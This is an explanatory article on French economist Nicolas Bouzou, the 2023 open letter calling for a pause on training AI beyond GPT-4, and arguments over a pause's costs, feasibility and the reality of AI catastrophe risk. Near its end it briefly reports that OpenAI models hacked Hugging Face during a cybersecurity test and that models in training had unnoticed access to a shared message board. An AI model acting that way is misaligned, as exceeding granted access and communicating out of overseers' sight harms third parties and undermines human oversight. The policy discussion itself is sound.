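# Nicolas Bouzou on fears about AI and the 2023 pause letter

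## Who Nicolas Bouzou is and what the pause letter asked for

Nicolas Bouzou (born 1976) is a French economist, essayist and media commentator whose books defend innovation against the fears it arouses. In March 2023 more than a thousand people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Opponents replied that a pause would slow progress and that the fears behind the letter were overstated. Both objections fit Bouzou's general outlook, but a search of published texts found nothing by him on the letter or on AI catastrophe. The search did not cover the archives of the broadcasters Europe 1, LCI and BFM.

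### Bouzou's public work

In 2006 Bouzou founded Asterès, a consulting firm that sells economic studies to public bodies and companies. He also writes a column for the weekly *L'Express*. IEDM's *Nicolas Bouzou*, an undated profile from a Montreal think tank that lists him as an associate researcher, also mentions his commentary on Radio Classique and a weekly appearance on the news channel BFM TV. Kyiv Post's *Nicolas Bouzou*, a more recent profile, lists Europe 1 and LCI. He also created the Belém Circle, which London Speaker Bureau's *Nicolas Bouzou*, a promotional page, describes as a think tank for progressive and liberal European intellectuals. "Liberal" has its French sense here, since Bouzou wants lower public spending, fewer civil servants and lower taxes on business.

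The earlier books apply that outlook to technology. *L'innovation sauvera le monde* ("Innovation will save the world") came out in 2016. A year later, in *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme* ("Work is the future of man"), Bouzou compared the fear that robots and AI would destroy jobs with the fear of the British textile workers who broke looms in the early nineteenth century. Bouzou argued that work would change but not disappear, and pointed to Denmark, Germany and South Korea, which had more robots than almost any other country and were close to full employment. This evidence is a correlation between countries, and it concerns jobs, not whether people could lose control of an AI system. The book also came out six years before the pause letter, so it is not a response to it.

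### Who wrote and signed the letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from technology. Its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its staff drafted the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which followed on 31 March, the other signatories had no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

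The published copy of the letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the news broke on 29 March. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported that day that the signatories already included Musk, Wozniak and Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and winner of the Turing Award. Two heads of AI companies had also signed, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Musk had helped to found OpenAI, the company the letter concerned most directly, but left its board in 2018 and later criticised its turn towards profit.

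By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The Future of Life Institute printed a sample of prominent signatories with the letter, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and two Sorbonne specialists in AI, Raja Chatila and Laurence Devillers. The sample also includes three research scientists at Google's laboratory DeepMind, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

These totals need some care because the letter leaked before its planned release and the names of people who had never signed were added. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It also conceded that some genuine signatories did not agree with everything in the text, so a signature is evidence of concern but not necessarily of support for each clause.

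### What the signatories feared

The letter gives its reasons before it makes its request, mostly as questions. It asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The last two questions concern what researchers call existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. That phrase does not appear in the body of the letter, but it does appear in titles cited in the footnotes and in the names of signatories' institutions, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

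The signatories also gave reasons other than extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still sign out of worry about propaganda and jobs. But those two worries may not justify this particular pause, since models no stronger than GPT-4 can also write propaganda, and the pause would have left them running.

### The request, clause by clause

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". Training is the computation that builds an AI model from data, before people use it. The pause would have stopped companies from building more powerful models, but OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, which was then its latest language model.

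The letter does not define "more powerful", as Kahn noticed the day it was published. Two days later the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in, so that a pause might cover every run above some threshold, but it named no threshold. It also restated the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is not quite the same, because a smaller model with better data or methods can outperform a larger one. Using computation is still sensible, because a laboratory can estimate it before a run starts, but learns what a model can do only after training it, when it is too late to ban the training.

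The letter called for a pause that would begin immediately and last "at least 6 months". It set no maximum length, which matters a good deal for any estimate of what the pause would have cost.

The letter called on "all AI labs" to pause and said the pause should "include all key actors". In practice, it would have affected only developers able to train something beyond GPT-4, which the institute itself described as a very small pool. A university group or a start-up working with smaller models could have carried on as before.

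The letter required compliance to be "public and verifiable" but gave no method for verifying it. It called for "oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computational capability", which is roughly what an inspector would need, but listed this among the institutions policymakers were supposed to build alongside the pause. The means of checking the pause would therefore have arrived, at best, partway through it. Kahn's report adds that watermarks on AI-generated content could expose companies that broke the moratorium. The letter itself proposed watermarks only to help people tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models.

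The letter said that if the companies could not put a pause in place quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, either agreed among those who carry it out or imposed by governments. The signatories wanted the companies to agree to a halt themselves, with a government-imposed one as a fallback. They did not specify which governments should act, under what law, or how long "quickly" was. The sentence about governments turns a request to companies into a public policy proposal, but it is the least developed in the letter.

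### What the six months were for

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write a shared set of safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI. Outside experts were to audit and oversee the protocols, and a system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter would require developers to prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt, the demanding standard that prosecutors must meet in criminal court. A footnote cites as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but these set a weaker standard. They say AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which allows a developer to take reasonable risks.

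Meanwhile research was to turn towards improving the systems that already existed. The letter lists eight qualities to work on, among them accuracy, safety, robustness and alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Policymakers had their own list of seven items:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of the most capable systems and of large computing resources
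- watermarking and other ways to establish where content came from
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Nobody involved seems to have believed that all this could be done in six months. The Future of Life Institute wrote that it would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and presented the pause as a way to gather political will. At the launch press conference, Bengio said, "Six months is not going to be enough", according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*, a statement from Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, guessed that the signatories had meant the letter "probably, as a conversation starter", Fortune (2023) reported. Tegmark told The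 Guardian (2023) in September, when no pause had followed, that he had never expected the companies to stop.

### Was it a call to halt AI in general?

The signatories wanted a step back from the race to build ever larger and less predictable models. The letter states, "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general", and looks forward to an "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. Two days later, the institute repeated that the pause would cover neither all research nor products already on the market. Criticism of a ban on medical AI or the everyday use of chatbots, for example, therefore does not apply to the letter.

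The signatories also made a second, more open-ended demand. They wrote that developers should build powerful systems only when "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that people can manage the dangers. They set no date for this. If it is a condition for resuming development, the pause would last until people had that confidence, which could take six months or thirty years.

The letter's reasoning is close to the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify protective measures before anyone has proved the harm. The letter does not name the principle and goes a little beyond it. The signatories wanted developers to hold back until there were good grounds for confidence, which moves the burden of proof onto the developers.

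The historical parallels do not settle whether the letter sought a short break or an indefinite ban. A footnote to the letter lists human cloning, changes to the human germline (which children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics as examples of technologies that society has paused. Many countries still forbid the first two, which supports readers who fear an indefinite ban. In its answers to critics, the institute chose a gentler example that better suits the letter's defenders, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Scientists had already halted some experiments, and the conference prohibited certain kinds and set rules for the rest. Biotechnology then made great progress.

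The signatories also claimed some support from the industry. They quoted a statement in which OpenAI accepted that "at some point" independent review might be important before training future systems, and that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast their use of computation grew. "That point is now", the signatories added. This was effective rhetoric, but OpenAI had conceded less than they asked for, because a company could accept both review and slower growth and still train its next model.

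### How the letter reached French readers

The news reached France at once. Manila Bulletin's *Musk and experts call for halt in 'giant AI experiments'* (2023) is a wire report datelined Paris, 29 March. On the same day, the business daily *Les Echos*, to which Bouzou has regularly contributed, published the letter in French as *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités*. The translation keeps the sentence saying that the pause does not cover AI in general, so French readers of the full text had no reason to think the signatories wanted to stop all AI development.

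The French translation made the letter sound stricter. Where the English has "confident", the French requires "la certitude" (certainty) that the effects of powerful systems are positive. OpenAI's "it may be important" became "il deviendra essentiel" (it will become essential). Hardly any technology could pass a test of certainty, so a critic who read the French could fairly have found the letter more extreme than one who read the English.

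Short summaries left out more of the request's limits. On 6 April the weekly *Courrier international* ran a translated *Wall Street Journal* column, *Intelligence artificielle. Cessons de jouer avec le feu !*, in which Noonan (2023) doubted that six months would be enough. The catalogue summary of the column describes the request as a six-month moratorium "sur les recherches en IA" (on AI research) and does not mention GPT-4 or training. Three weeks later, the magazine published an eight-page dossier, *Intelligence artificielle, fini de rire* (Courrier international, 2023), whose summary also refers to a call for a moratorium without giving its limits.

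### Bouzou's dated statements, 2023 to 2026

One traceable publication by Bouzou from these years, a book about fear and confidence in the future, comes close to the subject. The bookseller's description opens with French politics, not AI.

- 8 February 2024: Bouzou (2024), *La civilisation de la peur* ("The civilisation of fear"), published by XO, with the subtitle *Pourquoi et comment garder confiance en l'avenir* ("Why and how to keep confidence in the future").

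## The argument that a pause would cost progress

People who say that a pause would hold back progress can mean that useful inventions would arrive late, that rivals would take the lead while companies that complied stood still, or that governments could have regulated AI without halting anything. The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) made all three arguments in *Moratoire artificiel*, an essay in the April 2023 issue of the French review *Esprit*. The search found nothing by Bouzou on the letter and no critic who answered him on it. Most of the arguments below come from Innerarity's essay and are not a record of what Bouzou thinks.

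### Medicine and other lost benefits

Innerarity's argument about benefits has roughly this form:

1. AI can save lives and reduce suffering in medicine, and it can help save energy and limit climate change.
2. Much basic research is useful in many fields at once, so nobody can cleanly separate the work to stop from the work to keep.
3. A moratorium on AI would therefore hold back medicine along with everything else.
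4. So a moratorium would be a grave mistake.

Step 3 is wrong about this letter. Stuart Russell, who signed it, complains of "a lot of misunderstanding" in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, such as the belief that the letter bans AI research. A hospital team's model for reading scans would have been far below the GPT-4 threshold.

But the reply does not refute step 2. General models also do scientific work, and they do more of it as they get stronger. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that four years earlier AI models could hardly program at all, whereas they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He reports similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Most of that improvement came from models stronger than GPT-4, which the letter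 would have held up. A six-month pause would only have postponed the gains, so the question is what would be lost by the delay.

Innerarity adds that pausing has its own dangers, because today's systems have flaws that better ones might fix. But the signatories wanted laboratories to spend the pause fixing such flaws.

### What six months might cost

The following example is illustrative, and it is not Bouzou's. Take an economy that produces €3 trillion a year, about the size of France's, and suppose that AI adds 1 percentage point a year to its growth. After one year, output is €30 billion higher than it would have been without AI. If the gains start half a year late, output runs €15 billion a year below the path it would otherwise have followed. Over ten years the loss comes to €150 billion. (This ignores discounting, and also the first few months, when the gap is still opening.)

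Suppose a catastrophe would cost €300 trillion, which is a hundred years of output. The €150 billion pause would then pay for itself if it cut the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000 (€150 billion divided by €300 trillion).

Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models during a pause, so it would delay only part of AI's contribution, rather than all of it as in that version. If only a fifth of the gain depends on new models, the delay costs €3 billion a year and €30 billion over ten years, and the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000.

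The size of the economy drops out of the sum, so the result would be the same for France or for the world:

break-even cut in risk = (growth from AI × length of delay × years counted) ÷ (cost of catastrophe, in years of output)

With the first set of numbers this is 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 ÷ 100 = 0.0005.

The example counts ten years of lost growth against a hundred years of lost output, which favours the pause. If the economy never makes up the lost half-year, and we count that loss over a hundred years too, the break-even cut rises tenfold, to 0.5 points, or to 0.1 points if a fifth of the gain is at stake. Defenders of a pause can reply that laboratories would catch up, since chips and ideas would accumulate in the meantime and the first training run after the pause could be bigger. Each further six months of pause adds €15 billion a year to the loss, and the signatories set no maximum length.

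These are also cuts in absolute risk. In the first version of the example, a pause must remove at least 0.05 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. That is a twentieth of the risk for somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. It is more than the whole risk for somebody who puts the chance at 0.01%, so no pause could meet that person's threshold. A pause could also raise the risk if it drove training into secrecy or gave a careless rival the lead, and it would then be a mistake even if it had no other downside.

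### Is one point of growth realistic?

The French Treasury economists Besson, Dozias and colleagues (2024), in *Les enjeux économiques de l'intelligence artificielle*, judged that it was too early to detect any effect of AI on growth in the data, and they called efforts to measure such effects exploratory. Cette and Chaney (2024), in *Intelligence artificielle*, discussed AI in the context of a long slowdown in labour productivity and described a return to faster growth as a hope.

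Firmer numbers exist for the United States, though they measure something a little different. In *Les deux moteurs du boom de l'IA*, a French translation of an analysis from November, the American economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to assess the AI boom. He estimated that building data centres had by itself raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of what goes into them. Adding the accompanying stock market boom brought the figure to about 0.6%.

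That 0.6% comes from spending and is a rise in the level of output, whereas the example assumes a full point of extra growth every year. Furman thinks he can see the first signs of higher productivity, but he considers them small and debatable and leaves them out. So the assumption of one point is generous to opponents of a pause, at least if the past is any guide. Treating the 0.6% as a yearly addition to growth overstates it, but even then the break-even cut in risk falls from 0.05 to 0.03 points.

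The conclusion does not depend much on whether the past is a good guide, which it may not be, given how fast the models have improved. Even if AI added 5 points a year, the break-even cut would be only 0.25 points.

A pause might also do more immediate damage by ending the AI investment boom. Furman estimates that if data-centre construction stopped and the stock market gains vanished, the United States would lose about half a point of growth in the following year and a quarter of a point in the year after. In the Federal Reserve's model, that falls well short of a recession. A six-month halt to training should do less harm, since companies would still need data centres to run the models they sell, although investors might panic anyway. Higher spending in other sectors would also replace part of the lost investment. The American economy was already at full employment by the Federal Reserve's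 reckoning, and in that situation extra AI investment pushes up interest rates and squeezes sectors such as housing.

*With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026), a note from the French statistical office Insee, finds that digital investment adds more to growth in the United States than in France, so France has less of this growth to lose from a pause.

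### Would rivals stop?

A pause that only some developers observed would cost them their lead and might not make anyone safer. Innerarity thinks this is the likely result:

1. States compete through technology, and a leading company that stops puts its position at risk.
2. So neither states nor companies have a reason to accept a binding halt.
3. Even if they promised one, nobody could make sure that training did not continue in secret.
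4. So a moratorium would fail, and it would also make a fairly open field more opaque.

The last step depends on an openness that was already disappearing. When OpenAI released GPT-4, two weeks before the letter became public, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training. The worry about secret training is more serious, and the campaign group Pause IA has tried to answer it.

Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* proposes monitoring the hardware. Training a large model takes specialised chips, and very few companies can supply them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan is the only company able to manufacture those chips, and Nvidia designs the best processors for AI. Governments could therefore track the chips much as they track materials for nuclear weapons. This is a good answer to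 the claim that nobody could check whether a pause was being observed, but it does not explain why governments would want to check.

Pause IA cites surveys in which almost 70% of the public support a pause and more than 60% support a treaty banning artificial general intelligence. It also lists earlier treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, under which emissions of substances that deplete the ozone layer have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. Its main example is human cloning, on which the United Nations adopted only a declaration. Some 60 countries still went on to ban cloning wholly or in part, and nobody has confirmed a case of it. Pause IA infers that a series of national bans might be enough for AI too.

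The precedents are weaker than they look. Manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and a cloned human being is of little use to an army or a company, whereas powerful AI is useful to both. The Biological Weapons Convention, also on the list, is closer to the case of AI, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme for years. Violations of an AI pause would be easier to detect, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory.

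Pause IA also suggests that the United States, or even California, could start alone because China and everyone else were well behind. That argument had weakened by late 2026, when the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by only some months. American law may also be an obstacle. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the course of AI, points out that no existing American statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or limits on what a model can do. A president would have to stretch emergency laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the Supreme Court has already ruled, by six to three, that one such law does not authorise peacetime tariffs.

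Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, assume that rivals do not trust each other. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the proposal, and people would keep the AI applications they already have. If the two governments signed such an agreement, most of Innerarity's objection would no longer apply.

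But governments take years to negotiate a treaty, and the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted laboratories to stop at once, for as little as six months. The argument that a pause is feasible therefore supports a different and much longer one, which would also delay progress more. Innerarity was right to expect that the companies would refuse the pause the signatories requested.

### Who would gain from a pause

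Innerarity suspects that the signatories included an alliance of losers, people who were behind in the race and would profit if it slowed down. He also accuses some early signatories of inconsistency because they had never taken such measures themselves. He names Elon Musk, who he says had dismantled the ethics committees in his own companies. The French association Alliance VITA also asked, in *Call for a Pause in Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2023), whether Musk wanted time to catch up. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

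That some signatories stood to gain from a pause is a weak argument against it, because a warning can be both self-interested and correct. The suspicion also does not fit every signatory. Bengio and Russell are university researchers and had no lagging company to rescue. Even Musk's worry was not new. He had joined more than 1,000 experts in a 2015 letter on the dangers of autonomous weapons, according to European Scientist's *ChatGPT, un nouvel outil au service de l'algorithmocratie*. Suspicion about motives is a reason to give a signature less weight as testimony, but it does not weaken the reasons given in the letter.

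Innerarity makes a separate objection about the effects of a pause, regardless of anyone's intentions. He argues that a moratorium would favour the companies that already had large language models, the systems whose risks the signatories wanted to reduce. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 for six months without fear that a competitor would release something better.

The idea that a pause would protect dominant companies is hard to reconcile with his claim that they would never agree to one because it might endanger their position. Both could be true if each company would gain from a general pause but lose if it stopped alone. That would explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter even if a pause suited them.

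The letter's threshold also weakens the objection. Laboratories trailing OpenAI could have kept training until they reached the level of GPT-4, while OpenAI could not have moved beyond it. OpenAI's technical lead would have shrunk, though its sales would have been safe. The worry grows with a longer pause, because a few companies might end up with a protected market. Pause IA also warns that companies will gain a say in their own regulation and get the pause lifted too soon. The growth calculation above does not include any cost of this kind.

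### Regulation instead of a pause

Innerarity proposes regulating AI while it develops. He compares the letter to the British law of 1865 that required early road vehicles to travel behind a pedestrian carrying a red flag. People eventually learned to control vehicles at speed, so safety did not depend on keeping them at walking pace. He also borrows the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship on the open sea because they cannot return to port.

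Innerarity cited the European Union's AI Act as evidence. The Commission had proposed it almost two years before the letter, and he thought that even if the Union adopted it in 2023, it would probably take another two years to apply in the member states. He thought it was slow because the subject is hard, and concluded that nobody could do such work in six months. He also asked how half a year could be enough to remove the threat if it is so serious.

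Innerarity was right about the timing. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, but the Commission could not inspect general-purpose models or fine their providers until August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. This delay also counts against relying on regulation alone, because AI companies released several generations of models while the lawmakers worked. Innerarity himself calls the gap between fast technology and slow rules increasingly worrying, and he grants that a moratorium would let lawmakers write the rules before research moved on. His dilemma is an objection to a pause of six months, and someone who accepts it could just as well ask for three years.

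The signatories asked for both a pause and regulation, so the choice between the two is partly a false one. They disagree with Innerarity about whether anyone should stop training AI systems in the meantime.

### What happened after the letter

No laboratory paused in 2023, so the letter did not reduce growth or improve safety through delay. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, reported in June that Musk had never expected companies to heed the call. If that is true, Musk can hardly have been counting on a pause to help him catch up. His signature would also be weak evidence about whether a six-month pause would have been worth the lost progress, since he did not expect one to happen. Innerarity had already suggested reading the letter as a way to draw attention to an urgent problem, in which case its benefits never depended on a pause.

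In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi lists Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, among the signatories. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company. The heads of the leading laboratories had not signed the 2023 letter.

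The employees asked for the means to slow down and left open when to use them. Building those means takes money and staff, but it doesn't delay any model until somebody decides to slow down. If verification worked, a government could start a pause quickly and catch a company that cheated, and Innerarity's third premise would no longer hold. A short pause would also be worth more if governments could save it for the moment of greatest danger. According to thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the debate about when that moment comes grew more anxious after OpenAI's models hacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Nobody had noticed until then that models in training had for months had access to what amounted to a shared message board.

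Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay, holding off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The earlier example gives a rough ceiling for the cost. If the economy lost the full percentage point of growth every year for fourteen years, the losses up to 2040 would total about €2.9 trillion, and the delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1 percentage point to justify them. If only a fifth of that growth were at stake, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough. The real cost should be lower, because slowing down costs less than stopping, but it is still far above the cost of a six-month pause.

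In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had unilaterally put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. In December, the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

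Six weeks of waiting is a lot for two or three days of delay, which supports the argument that competitors carry on when one company stops. But the cost to society is also low, because customers can buy from those competitors. If useful capabilities also slip by only two or three days, the loss in the example is about €0.2 billion a year, or €2 billion over ten years, and the delay is worthwhile once it cuts the risk by 0.0007 percentage points. Anthropic itself may lose a good deal more by falling behind. The estimate in days also leaves out whatever its engineers fix during the six weeks, which was Amodei's reason for waiting.

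## The argument that fears of AI catastrophe are overstated

The value of a pause depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny can reject the letter even if a pause would have had very few drawbacks. Bouzou comes closest to that position in print in *La civilisation de la peur*.

### What Bouzou says about fear

In his presentation of a new edition, which he wrote after the dissolution of the French parliament in June 2024, Bouzou distinguishes justified fear, which can protect us, from excessive and irrational fear, which breeds distrust and feeds populism. He wants to fight the "marchands de peur" (merchants of fear), and his publisher blames the media, social networks and defeatist, resentful intellectuals. Bouzou thinks it probable that by 2050 work will be less arduous, many people will live to a hundred in good health and humanity will have slowed global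 warming.

None of this mentions AI, and the search found no review, interview or later column in which Bouzou applies it to AI or changes his mind in 2025 or 2026. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't show which kind of fear the fear of AI is. His optimism doesn't settle the question either, because a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% can consistently think that 2050 will probably look the way Bouzou describes.

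People who call the fears overstated tend to run together three arguments:

- Past technologies raised fears that did not come true.
- Fear of AI has social or psychological causes.
- AI is a tool without aims of its own.

In 2017, Bouzou made the argument from past technologies, but only about jobs. The 2024 book gives social causes for fear in general. The search found nothing in which he argues that AI has no aims, so this section has to cite other people for that argument.

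### Past fears that did not come true

In 2017, Bouzou gave the example of the British workers who broke looms. Their fear was partly right, because power looms ruined the handloom weavers, whose wages fell for decades. But employment in the country as a whole grew, which supports Bouzou's claim that work would change but not disappear.

Economists still find it useful to compare AI with earlier technological revolutions. In *L'intelligence artificielle, quels effets sur l’emploi ?*, a French Treasury study, Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026) note that AI worries people as those revolutions did, and that 62% of French people see it as a risk to jobs. They describe two opposing effects on employment, one of which is that AI replaces workers whose tasks it can automate. History is good evidence here because the same two effects operated in earlier revolutions.

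It is much weaker evidence about losing control of AI, because a loom could put a weaver out of work but could not plan, copy itself or help design a better loom.

Suppose we ignore that difference and count AI as one more technology. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a run of identical results, gives a rough idea of how much comfort the past offers:

chance that the next alarm is genuine = 1 ÷ (number of false alarms so far + 2)

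The rule assumes that all the alarms are alike and that we started with no idea how often alarms are genuine. After 20 false alarms in a row, the chance that the next one is genuine is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. At that risk, the six-month pause in the earlier example would be worthwhile if it removed about a ninetieth of the danger. The chance would fall to 0.05% only after about 2,000 false alarms in a row, and the pause would then have to remove the entire risk to be worthwhile.

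The rule is crude, and someone with good reasons to start from a lower figure will end with a lower one. But the critic should then state those reasons, because the lower result depends on them.

Some past alarms were justified, including those about asbestos, leaded petrol and the ozone layer. Governments acted on the ozone warning and so limited the damage. When a feared harm never arrives, the warning may therefore have helped prevent it. It is also hard to judge the risk of extinction from history, because anyone alive to look back would see a past without human extinction, however large the risk had been.

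Yoshua Bengio helped invent the technology, so he does not fit the image of someone who fears whatever is new. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explains that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that an unexpected acceleration changed his mind.

Bengio writes that there is no guarantee that nobody will soon develop dangerous autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals. But there is no guarantee against most disasters, so this shows that the danger is possible but not how probable it is.

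### Overstated by how much?

In September 2026, Atlantico's *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* brought together several French commentators to discuss whether AI really had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, after researchers at Anthropic and other experts had warned of an uncontrollable AI.

Such a figure is a degree of belief, because nobody can calculate it from past cases as an insurer does for house fires. It may well be too high. If it is a hundred times too high, the risk is 0.1%, and the pause in the earlier example would have to remove half of that risk to be worthwhile, which would be hard to do in six months. A critic who could show a hundredfold exaggeration would therefore have a strong case against the letter. Showing that people exaggerate somewhat is much easier, but it barely weakens the case for a pause.

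Bengio took up a related objection in his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Some critics liken worry about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite prize justifies the bet however small the chance of winning. Bengio answers that the probabilities experts give are not tiny, so the risk is worth taking seriously even without an infinite stake. He also replies to people who think human-level AI is decades away that laws and treaties take a long time to prepare too.

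The reply to the Pascal comparison works only if the experts' probabilities are at least somewhat reliable. They are guesses by people who disagree widely. But a sceptic's near-zero figure is also a guess, and it needs more support than a figure of a few percent because it is a more confident estimate.

### Explaining why people are afraid

In *La peur, stratégie médiatique*, the journalist Francis Pisani applies something like Bouzou's diagnosis to AI. He reports that two-thirds of French people see AI as a threat, and he blames mainstream media coverage, science fiction and the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Atlantico gives his argument some support, since it illustrated its article on extinction with a photograph of humanoid robots at a Warsaw demonstration for AI regulation.

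Other French critics blame the industry for the fears. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told *Libération* that AI producers often spread the alarming stories themselves, because a technology beyond human control has an almost magical aura, and that they have done so in three waves since the late 1980s. The journalist Thibault Prévost made a similar case in *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024), whose subtitle asks why Silicon Valley sells us the apocalypse. *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), an article in the French trade-union magazine NVO, adds that belief in extinction helps the technology giants steer public debate and influence regulation.

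Bouzou's merchants of fear are journalists and gloomy intellectuals, whereas these critics blame company executives for spreading fear. Both accounts could be true.

If newspapers would print frightening stories whether or not AI was dangerous, the number of frightened readers is weak evidence of danger. That is a fair reason to disregard opinion polls, including the ones Pause IA cites, as evidence of risk, though they may still show that a pause would be popular. But this explanation of the fear, like the suspicion about the signatories' motives, doesn't address the reasons for thinking AI is dangerous.

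Investors in AI companies and ministers who want data centres also have reasons to play down the risk, but those reasons don't prove that the risk is high.

The marketing explanation is also partly wrong about the history. Lux Éditeur's *Foreign Rights*, the catalogue of Prévost's publisher, describes the people who had developed the software as announcing that it could wipe us out and calling for a moratorium on research. But the people who developed the software and the people who called for a moratorium were mostly different. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. Two months later, they signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement did not call for a moratorium. Prévost's suspicion therefore fits the later statement better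 than the letter.

Not everyone who worries about AI is a defeatist. In *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, the doctor and essayist Laurent Alexandre expects AI to surpass nearly all humans in intelligence in 2027 and wants France to adapt much faster. He thinks AI might govern better than politicians, but he considers it extremely dangerous to hand over power to it. He would forbid AI to improve itself without control or to make decisions without human permission.

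### A tool without aims

If AI has no aims, it cannot turn against anyone, and the danger lies entirely with the people who use it. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, supplies the usual starting point. An intelligent being thinks, reflects and draws on its experience, he writes, and ChatGPT does none of this. He calls it a sophisticated mathematical formula that uses statistics and a large body of text to produce its answers. Villani was describing ChatGPT and not arguing about catastrophe, but a critic of the letter could continue from there:

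1. An AI system is a formula and does not think.
2. Something that does not think has no aims.
3. Something without aims cannot work against the people who made it.
4. So fear of losing control of AI is a mistake.

Step 2 is the weak one. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Sept questions sur l’IA*, a French translation of his posts, complains that the debate confuses autonomous, goal-directed behaviour with intelligence. Plants and insects are largely goal-directed, but we don't usually call them intelligent. If he is right, a system can pursue a goal without thinking in Villani's sense, just as a chess program can beat the person who built it without wanting anything.

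Acemoglu, who signed the pause letter, fears that laboratories are building a distorted intelligence, impressive in some respects but without the general good fit with its surroundings that he thinks real intelligence has. He does not conclude that superintelligence is coming, and his view is a reason to doubt some of the more dramatic forecasts. But a capable system that fits its surroundings badly could still do a lot of damage.

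Step 1 is also much weaker now as a claim about what AI can do. Alexandre points to mathematics researchers who used to insist that AI would never solve high-level problems and now find that it can surpass them. If such a system is a formula, then a formula can surpass mathematicians. In *L'IA rend fou*, a July 2026 interview in Regards, Villani recalls that in 2018 he roughly defined AI as any electronic technique that automates a task people would have thought reserved for humans. That definition is about what a machine does, and whether a machine is dangerous also depends on what it does.

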